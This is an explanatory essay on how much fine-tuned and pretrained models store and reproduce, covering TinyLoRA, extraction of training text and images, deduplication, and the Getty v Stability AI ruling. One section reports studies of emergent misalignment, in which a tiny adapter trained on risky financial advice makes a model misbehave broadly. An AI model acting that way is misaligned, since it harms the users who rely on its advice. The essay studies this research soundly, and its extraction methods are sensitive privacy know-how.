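*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA. Morris also led the capacity measurements. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Accuracy was 76% before training. Training a single number raised it by about 4 points, training 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits) raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

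They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks, four of which appear below.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

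Thirteen numbers thus produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion, and 196 produced 87% of it.

The untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second, which takes its baseline from another group's evaluation. The weights are the same, so the 12-point difference must come from how the evaluators posed the questions and scored the answers. Part of the headline 15-point gain is therefore probably the model learning to answer the way the test expects. That explanation is less convincing for the harder benchmarks, where the gains are larger, though Morris and colleagues suggest that learning to write longer solutions may account for much of the improvement.

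In a follow-up, *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained ten models from four families. Their method tries out settings of the few trainable numbers and uses the scores to choose the next setting, without computing how each parameter should change. With four numbers or fewer, it matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning. When they scored each model on its single most likely answer, the search overtook reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempted solutions on average, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning. The search also needs no more memory than running the model.

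### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also misbehaves on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code. Turner and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a single rank-one adapter can produce it.

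In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The largest matrices in its layers measure 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-one adapter on a single matrix has at most 18,944 numbers, about one for every 780,000 parameters in the model. The researchers trained the adapter on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Another language model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned replies rose sharply as soon as training on the risky advice began.

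Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect but doubt how robust the related findings are. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training, but Rao and colleagues saw this turn only in the first round of training. The model's answers to openly harmful requests also did not change much.

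Broad misalignment here means misbehavior on many topics, though it may be infrequent on each. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training of Betley and colleagues on a 32-billion-parameter model and found that 4.8% of all replies, and 6.6% of coherent replies, were misaligned. Different test questions could give quite different figures.

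### Selecting an ability and storing one

If a model already has an ability, a small edit to its weights can bring that ability out in the way a catalog number picks out a book. A 20-bit number can pick out any one of a million books, even if each contains millions of bits, because the number's length depends on how many books there are to choose from, not on how long they are.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use bits to distinguish eliciting, where training brings out an existing ability, from teaching, where it adds a new one. To measure what a model learns, they add up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers. If 100 training answers take 60 bits in total, and the finished model needs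 0.1 bits for each new answer, training has supplied 50 bits of information that generalizes.

Suppose a model already knows 1,024 rules, considers them equally likely, and must find out which one applies. An answer that only one rule would produce has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it carries 10 bits, which is enough to identify the rule. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses. A single example can show the model which kind of response the user wants without teaching it any arithmetic.

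Teaching is slower because the model has to encounter each new fact. If a task requires 1,000 unrelated facts and each training example presents one at random, the model needs about 7,500 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues intend these as simplified illustrations, but experiments support the same conclusion. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of models, reports that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

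If the ability comes from the model, the same edit should do less for a model that lacks it. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found this pattern after training Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model reasoned much better afterwards, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved slightly or got worse. Morris and colleagues likewise found that very small edits helped larger models more, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models of similar performance. They mention that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case some of what the edit brings out could be memorized solutions.

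In the misalignment case, the adapter was trained only on financial advice, so the model's harmful replies on other subjects must draw on what it already knew. Rao and colleagues report that other researchers have identified an internal feature resembling a toxic persona, whose activation controls the misbehavior in several models. A rank-one adapter supplies only one direction of change, but that is enough to strengthen such a feature.

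The training method also matters. With 13 numbers, supervised training on written solutions reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training uses capacity to reproduce the wording of the solutions, whereas a reward carries at most one bit per attempt and concerns only whether the answer is right. But reinforcement learning is limited because it can reward only what the model already produces some of the time, as the planted secrets showed.

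### What a small edit cannot teach

Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, so training them can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different models. Suppose someone picks a random string of 704 bits, the length used in the capacity experiments, and prompts each model for it with the same fixed prompt. If every model gives its single most likely reply, they can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ of the 2⁷⁰⁴ possible strings. The chance that any of them outputs the chosen string is therefore at most 1 in 2⁴⁹⁶. This limit applies to the edit as a whole, so it holds however the edit divides its bits.

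By the same reasoning, an edit can add only a limited number of facts. The next table uses the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented, each with 47.6 bits of attributes. It compares the capacity they measured, 2 bits per parameter, with the absolute limit of 16 bits per parameter.

| Edit | Numbers trained | Biographies at 2 bits each | Biographies at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, smallest headline result | 13 | 0 | 4 |
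| TinyLoRA, 87% of the full gain | 196 | 8 | 65 |
| Rank-one adapter on one large matrix of a 14-billion-parameter model | 18,944 | about 800 | about 6,400 |
| Rank-one adapters throughout an 8-billion-parameter model | 3 million | about 126,000 | about 1 million |

No training method can fit the details of a company's 10,000 new products into 13 numbers. Rank-one adapters throughout the model might have room for them. *Bits That Count* uses such capacity limits to predict when an adapter will perform worse than full fine-tuning.

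The sizes in the table are not always enough to prove that an edit only selects behavior the model already has. An adapter with 18,944 numbers has room for a fair amount of new content, so the argument that emergent misalignment is selection depends on the results from the unrelated test questions. The 13-number edit is small enough for its size to settle the question, because 208 bits cannot hold a method for solving competition problems unless the model already has nearly all of it.

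The number of trained parameters therefore limits how many unfamiliar facts fine-tuning can add, but not how much it can change the model's behavior. Similar weights are not evidence that two models behave alike, so testing the original model is no substitute for testing the edited one.

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability or have it without showing it, and Donoway and colleagues point out that the two can look the same. If training a few hundred bits makes the model succeed, it already had most of what the task requires, and people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out the ability. If such a small edit fails, the ability may still be there, since supervised training and reinforcement learning gave such different results with the same 13 numbers. The success of small edits in mathematics is weak evidence about other fields, where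 models may have less to select from.

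## Repeated and atypical training examples

Models memorize a text more strongly when the training data contains many copies of it. They also memorize texts that are hard to predict from the rest of the data, such as the rare-token sequences that stood out in the capacity experiments. Both tendencies concentrate a model's storage on a small part of its training data. Developers can remove duplicates, but rare texts are harder to handle because a model may have to memorize some of them to be accurate.

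### Copies in web text

Repetition in web text is very uneven. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) examined C4, a collection of 360 million web pages whose creators had already removed repeated paragraphs. Only about 3% of the pages closely matched another page. Most groups of matching pages were pairs, but 280 groups contained more than 5,000 pages, and the largest contained 250,933. One 61-word passage about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times.

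Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how repetition in the training data affects extraction. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the models' 825-gigabyte training dataset. They gave a model the beginning of a training sequence, had it choose the most probable token at every step, and counted the sequence as extractable if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. Because a uniform sample would have contained very few heavily repeated sequences, they drew a second sample with equal numbers of sequences from each range of repeat counts, up to about 900 copies.

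In this second sample, the share of extractable sequences increased log-linearly with three quantities. Each time one of them doubled, the share rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points.

- **Model size.** Ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points, or about 6 points per doubling.
- **Number of copies.** The models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of those with 100 copies.
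- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

To estimate how many sequences are easy to guess, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The uniform sample gives much lower figures. Even with a prompt of 950 tokens, the largest model completed only 7% of the sequences, and GPT-2 completed 2%. From these results, Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model. At one bit per character, that 1% comes to about 8 billion bits, which fits within the model's capacity of about 22 billion bits. Spread evenly over the whole Pile, the same capacity would be only 0.03 bits per character.

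These models are small and old by current standards, and the relations differ between model families. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model could complete a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has about 500 times fewer parameters. The choice and cleaning of training data can therefore matter more than a very large difference in model size.

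### Faster than proportional growth

An attacker who has no training text to use as a prompt must wait for the model to produce a passage on its own. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each training passage appeared. A passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, rather than the ten times expected if models reproduced passages in proportion to their frequency.

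This result and the log-linear relation, in which each additional copy matters less than the one before, come from different measurements. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of sequences that a model completes when given their beginnings, which cannot exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a passage appears in random output, where the model must draw every token correctly, so small improvements compound. Raising the probability of each token from 80% to 95% makes a 25-token passage about 70 times as likely, raising its probability from 0.4% to 28%. Compounding may explain part of the steep rise, although Kandpal and colleagues leave the cause open.

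### The mean before and after deduplication

Suppose a dataset contains one document 500 times and 999 other documents once each. A model trained on this dataset can recite the repeated document and two unusual documents from the other 999. The developer then removes the extra copies and trains a new model, which can recite only the two unusual documents.

| | Before deduplication | After deduplication |
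|---|---|---|
| Entries in the dataset | 1,499 | 1,000 |
| Different documents the model can recite | 3 | 2 |
| Mean memorization rate over entries | 33.5% | 0.2% |
| Mean memorization rate over different documents | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Deduplication lowers the mean over entries by a factor of about 170, although it protects only one document. Before deduplication, the mean makes it look as if a third of the documents are at risk, when only three are. Afterwards, it is close to zero, but the two unusual documents are at the same risk as before. An auditor who tests 100 of the 1,000 documents at random has an 81% chance of missing both.

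Deduplication also greatly reduces memorization in practice. Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 dataset, one on a version without near-duplicate pages, and one on a version without repeated runs of 50 tokens. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 copied from the training data. After one pass over the data, the share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original dataset, 0.19% for the one trained without near-duplicate pages, and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated runs. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well or better, and deduplication made the datasets up to 19% smaller.

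The share of output tokens that are copied has the same weakness as the mean over entries, because a few heavily copied passages can account for most of it. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this by counting distinct training sequences. In a million samples, the original model reproduced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained on deduplicated data reproduced 68,090. This twentyfold drop shows that deduplication protects many passages, not only the most copied ones.

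### Why an accurate learner memorizes rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learners must also memorize examples that occur only once, so removing every duplicate from a dataset would not prevent all memorization. The argument is about classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" or "plane".

1. Each label covers many distinct categories, such as different species of bird photographed close up or in flight. A learner often cannot label a category correctly until it has seen an example.
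2. The frequencies of these categories are heavy-tailed, so many categories appear exactly once in a dataset of n examples.
3. An example that appears once may come from a category with a frequency of about 1/n, which is likely to come up again. It may also be a freak case or a labeling mistake. The learner cannot tell which from a single example.
4. Failing to memorize an example from a useful category costs about 1/n in accuracy on new data, while memorizing a freak case costs almost nothing.
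5. The most accurate learner therefore memorizes all such examples, including the useless ones.

Feldman turns this reasoning into a theorem. In its simplest form, it states that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong).

The cost of each such example, τ₁, is the expected frequency of a category that has appeared exactly once:

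τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a category, and E is the average over categories. The probability that a category appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio is an average of the frequencies, weighted by how likely each is to produce exactly one example.

In a simple case, a dataset has 10,000 examples. A tenth of all inputs come from 1,000 uncommon categories, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Another tenth come from 100,000 oddities, each with a frequency of 1 in a million, and the rest come from common categories that appear many times in the dataset. On average, 368 uncommon categories and 990 oddities appear exactly once.

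A learner that memorizes all 1,358 of these examples can correctly label about 3.8% of future inputs that it would otherwise have to guess. The uncommon categories contribute 3.7 of those percentage points and the oddities 0.1. Almost three-quarters of the memorized examples barely improve accuracy, but a learner that did not memorize single examples would lose the useful ones too.

Feldman also calculates the added error from not fitting such examples for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common category has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their category, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error. If there are ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and ignoring the single examples adds about 7 percentage points. The added error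 is negligible when no categories have frequencies near 1/n.

The theorem concerns labels, which carry much less information than a page of text, so it does not establish that a language model must be able to recite rare pages. However, Feldman cites later work showing that, for some data distributions, accurate learning requires storing information about entire examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, states that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets, and warns that memorization can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

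### Measuring what one example contributes

To test the theory, researchers need to know how a model would have behaved without a particular example. Feldman defines the memorization of an example's label as the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on the same dataset without it. If these probabilities are 95% and 15%, the memorization score is 0.8. An ordinary photograph of a bee might score close to zero, because the model can learn to label it from other photographs of bees.

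Calculating this directly would require retraining the model many times for every example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data. For every training image, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. The same models also let them measure influence, the effect of one training image on the model's accuracy on a particular test image.

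In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but the influence measurements are more direct evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image substantially improved accuracy on a test image with the same label. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended on only one training image.

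Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. This average hides a much larger drop on the 888 test images in the influential pairs, which are fewer than a tenth of the test set. Accuracy on those images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

Some of this benefit is an artifact of how researchers collected the datasets. The strongest influences almost always linked a test image to a near-duplicate or a photograph from the same series in the training set, so the model was partly recognizing images it had effectively seen in training. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those linked similar but separate pictures, as the theory predicts.

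Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar pattern in three language tasks, using a different measure of memorization. Removing the most memorized examples reduced test accuracy more than removing random ones. In a set of film reviews, the most memorized negative sentences contained more positive phrases (36%) than negative sentences overall (23%). *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

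### Counterfactual memorization in language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They define a document's counterfactual memorization as the average accuracy of models trained with the document at predicting its next tokens, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some 2 million documents.

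Most documents had low scores. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 85% of articles never scored above 0.2 during training, while a few exceeded 0.6. The highest scores generally went to unconventional text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and multilingual pages. Reports of specific events often had the next highest scores. Articles written from a template, such as notices about new stock options, scored around 0.04.

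By this measure, copies make a document less memorized, because a model trained without one copy usually trains on others and predicts the text just as well. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the memorization score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. A widely copied software license can therefore have a counterfactual score near zero even if the model reproduces it perfectly. Because extraction tests measure what a model can reproduce and counterfactual scores measure how much its predictions depend on a single document, a low average on one is no evidence of a low average on the other.

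The models went through their training data 60 times, so they saw even a document with no duplicates 60 times. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes. The scores are therefore better evidence of which texts models memorize most readily than of how much a large model would memorize after seeing a text once.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for documents that improved predictions on new text. A document with a low memorization score never had much influence on any one new text, but a very high score did not guarantee influence. Maximum influence dropped considerably above a score of 0.4, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that many documents in that range were low-quality text. This supports Feldman's claim that learners memorize useful and useless rare examples together.

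### Near-copies that deduplication misses

Deduplication removes only texts that meet its definition of a duplicate, and models also learn from the near-duplicates it misses. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, studied copyright traps, artificial passages that writers can hide in their work to detect whether a developer has trained on it. They inserted ten versions of each 100-token trap into books, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them, and tested how well membership inference could identify the traps.

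| Version of the trap in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Variants with four replaced tokens provided about 90% of the improvement that exact copies did. Spreading the four replacements evenly was enough to evade filters that remove identical runs of 50 tokens. Such variants also occur naturally in the Pile, where almost 30% of repeated sequences had at least one near-copy differing by at most four tokens.

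*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), Imperial College London's announcement of results published in Nature Communications that January, estimates more generally that near-copies with 10% of their text changed have 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies on memorization. Even those with half their text changed still contribute something. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* raises the related problem that a model may complete a text word for word even when a search for overlapping runs of tokens does not count that text as part of the training data.

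Carlini and colleagues found that training on a deduplicated version of C4 cut the extractable share of sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data from 3.6% to 1.2%, but did not help for sequences with more than about 100 copies. They suspect that the filters missed some variants of the most copied texts, which would leave the model with many near-copies to learn from.

### Rare cases in fine-tuned models

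Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a model may see each example many times even if the dataset contains no duplicates. In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 9,723 medical questions and answers for 100 passes. They gave the model the first 100 characters of each example and counted how many of the following words it reproduced before its first mistake. The average was low, but the longest match was 16 words.

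In a random sample of 455 examples, the maximum was more likely to be 8 words than 16. If only one example reaches the true maximum, a sample of this size has a 4.7% chance of including it. Testing more examples therefore matters more for finding the worst case than for estimating the mean.

A long match does not prove that the model has memorized that example better than the rest. Li and colleagues found that the model's chance of getting a word right depended little on whether it had got the earlier words right. If every word had the same 50% chance of being correct, the average match would be one word, but the longest among 9,723 examples would typically be about 13. Part of the gap between the mean and the maximum can therefore arise by chance.

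The choice of surrounding data had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues put 200 of the medical examples into a general dataset of the same size, the longest match in the mixed dataset exceeded 50 words. Some of the 200 examples produced much longer or shorter matches than they had in the medical dataset, so a developer cannot determine how exposed a text is from the text alone. Dataset size also mattered. With only 256 examples, the longest match reached 70 words within the first 100 training steps, while with 1,024 it stayed below 20.

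### Protecting texts that occur once

Deduplication cannot make it safe to train on a password or medical record that occurs only once. Extraction of such texts is rare in the older models that researchers have studied most closely, but an average can understate the remaining risk. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether membership inference could pick out training passages from a model's output. The AUC was close to chance for passages with one copy, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best method identified 10% of them, 100 times as many as guessing would. It worked almost as well on the deduplicated model (AUC 0.87) as on the original (0.88).

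Differential privacy protects single examples more directly, by mathematically limiting how much any one example can change the model during training. The limit weakens when a text has many copies, because their effects add up, so Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplication even for models trained this way.

Feldman's argument implies that such a limit also reduces accuracy on rare categories. Feldman cites an experiment with images of house numbers in which a model reached 92.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 82.7% with differential privacy. In other experiments, accuracy fell more for groups with fewer training examples. A developer who judges the method by its average accuracy would therefore underestimate how much it reduces accuracy for those groups.

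## Stable Diffusion and the bytes-per-image argument

The storage argument drew wide public attention through lawsuits about images. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned images from the web. A group of artists sued, describing the model as a store of compressed copies of its training images. Critics of the lawsuit answered that the model's file is far too small to hold those copies.

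### Four gigabytes for five billion images

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organization, made the argument in a legal analysis of the artists' case. Stable Diffusion contains four gigabytes of information about more than 5 billion images, or less than one byte for each, while even the smallest image file contains thousands of bytes. EFF concluded that the model cannot be storing copies of all its training images, but explicitly left open whether it stores a copy of any of them.

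The number of bytes per image depends on the precision at which the parameters are stored and on how many training images one counts. The model's 890 million parameters take up about 1.8 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.6 gigabytes at 32 bits. Counts of the training images vary more, because the developers trained the model in stages on different selections from LAION-5B. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 160 million.

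| Size of the model | Average for 160 million images | Average for 5 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 4-gigabyte file | 25 bytes | 0.8 bytes |
| 2-gigabyte file | 12.5 bytes | 0.4 bytes |
| 0.4 gigabytes (3.6 bits per parameter) | 2.5 bytes | 0.08 bytes |

The last row gives the strongest version of the argument because it counts only what a model of this size could store in practice. However, its capacity figure comes from language models, and an image model's capacity could differ.

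An ordinary copy of an image takes far more bytes than any of these averages. According to expert evidence in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, or roughly 44,000 bytes per image. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites a finding that almost a third of 2 billion training images are near-duplicates. Excluding all of those would raise the average number of model bytes per remaining image by about half, which is far too little to close the gap.

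A 4-gigabyte file has room for about 90,000 images of 44,000 bytes each, or 0.06% of the 160 million training images. A recognizable near-copy may need much less space, because the model works on a compressed representation of each picture and can supply ordinary textures from general knowledge. If 4,000 bytes were enough, the file would have room for a million images, or 0.6%. On either assumption, the model can hold copies of fewer than 1% of its training images. As with text, this rules out the claim that the model is a compressed archive of its training set, but it does not rule out the claim that the model holds a particular picture.

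### The search for near-copies

Carlini and colleagues looked for particular pictures that the model had memorized. A diffusion model learns by removing random noise from training images, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if a prompt keeps producing the same picture from different noise, the model has probably memorized it.

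The researchers selected the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training set, because earlier work had found such images far more likely to be memorized. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, the researchers flagged those pictures as likely copies. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images only after that.

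To measure similarity, they used the distance

d(a, b) = √( ((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²) / n )

where the a's and b's are the color values of two pictures and n is the number of values, 786,432 for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. The researchers counted a generated picture as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image, and 94 training images met this standard. They also inspected the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye and found 13 more near-copies, which makes 107. (The preprint of *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* gives the total as 109, apparently an error in addition.)

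This standard excludes many pictures that someone might object to. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognizable one, but its distance from every training image was above 0.3, so it did not count as a copy. Of the copies found, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject, and 35% had an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

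They repeated the experiment on Imagen, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google had not released. They also tested the images in each training set that least resembled the others.

| Model and images tested | Images tested | Near-copies found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, most duplicated | 350,000 | 107 | 0.03% |
| Imagen, most duplicated | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, most unusual | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
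| Imagen, most unusual | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorizes more, and suggest that its larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset are responsible. The first two rows are weak evidence that Imagen memorizes more, because the 1,000 most duplicated images in a dataset should yield more copies per image than the top 350,000, whatever the model. If most of Stable Diffusion's 107 copies came from its own top 1,000, its rate there would be higher than Imagen's. The unusual images allow a fairer comparison, because the top 500 can be compared for both models. Imagen reproduced three and Stable Diffusion none, but this difference is small. If the models were equally prone to copying, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that all three copies came from Imagen.

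### What 0.03% measures

The 0.03% is the share of images in a deliberately chosen group that one method recovered copies of. The researchers picked these images because they were unusually likely to be memorized, so the rate among ordinary images is probably much lower. The experiment therefore doesn't support applying 0.03% to all 160 million images, which would predict about 49,000 memorized images.

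Even among the 350,000 images tested, the share that the model can reproduce could exceed 0.03%. Suppose a caption reproduces its image in 1% of attempts. In 500 attempts, the image would appear about five times on average, and the chance of it appearing at least ten times, as needed to be flagged, is only about 3%. Yet if users enter that caption 1,000 times, they should expect about ten copies. The search also used only the original captions and a faster generation method that lowered image quality, so other prompts or settings might have recovered more.

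The experiment shows that the model could reproduce at least 107 of its training images. This is compatible with the limit from the file size. At 44,000 bytes each, 107 images take up 4.7 megabytes, or about 0.1% of a 4-gigabyte file. Dividing the file size by the size of an image gives a ceiling somewhere between tens of thousands of images and a million, so the true number for this model lies between 107 and that ceiling.

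EFF's analysis is careful about storage but misstates the chance of copying. Citing research on memorization, EFF writes that the chance of the model duplicating a training image, even from a prompt designed to make it do so, is "literally less than one in a million". That figure probably comes from dividing 107 by either the 175 million generated pictures or the 160 million training images, which gives about 0.6 in a million. Neither result is the chance EFF describes. The method flagged a picture only if it appeared at least 10 times in 500 attempts, so for the images it found, the right caption produced a copy in at least 2% of attempts, at least 20,000 times the rate EFF gives.

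EFF also infers that at most a handful of rightsholders might have a claim, which treats a minimum as a maximum. A rightsholder's risk also depends on how many images they own. If the 107 copied images were a random selection from the training set, the owner of a single image would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being affected, but a photo library that owned 1% of the images would have about a 66% chance of owning at least one of the 107. In practice, widely duplicated pictures are more likely to be copied, so a library's actual risk depends on which pictures it owns.

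### How a diffusion model reproduces a picture

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* shows that popular models can copy a training image in a single step, without the usual gradual removal of noise. The training objective may explain why. It penalizes squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of all the images that fit the available evidence. Generation starts from pure noise, so the caption is the only evidence at that point.

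When thousands of different photographs share a caption such as "a dog on a beach", their average is a blur, and the model needs many further steps to settle on one picture. If a caption instead belongs to 100 copies of one photograph and to two other pictures, the average is 98% that photograph. A model that has learned this average will produce the photograph almost at once, so the caption in effect retrieves a stored image.

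This also helps explain why duplication alone may not be enough for memorization. Copies with many different captions, or with a caption that thousands of other pictures share, give the model no such key. The 2023 extraction paper describes heavy duplication as apparently necessary but not sufficient. Imagen's three unusual images are exceptions to the apparent need for duplication, since none had a duplicate in the training set. The same paper reports extracting training images from several other systems, including Midjourney, whose developer has not published its training data.

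Researchers can study memorization more fully in smaller models, because they can search for every training image. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and generated about a million pictures. They recovered 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. Membership inference, which tests whether a given image was in the training data, correctly identified about 70% of training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. As with language models, the researchers could detect far more training examples than they could extract.

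### Getty Images v Stability AI

In November 2025 two European courts ruled on whether a trained model contains copies of protected works. In the English case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the use of its pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about output after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples.

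Getty's remaining copyright claim was narrower. UK law forbids dealing in an article that the dealer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", and an imported article can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this test because making them had involved copying its photographs, but it did not argue that the finished weights contained any of them.

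On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an article, but held that an article that has never stored a work cannot be an infringing copy of it. She found that the trained model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

The bytes-per-image argument was part of the evidence. The judgment quotes a comparison between LAION-5B, which is 220 terabytes, and the model's weights, which are 3.44 gigabytes, or about 64,000 times smaller. Experts on both sides agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of billions of images.

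Both parties also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images. A technical primer they accepted explains that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual images, particularly duplicates and outliers. The size comparison therefore could not have shown that the model stored none of Getty's photographs. The basis for the finding was instead that Getty did not claim the weights included a reproduction of any of its works and that, as the judge recorded, there was no evidence that the model had memorized one.

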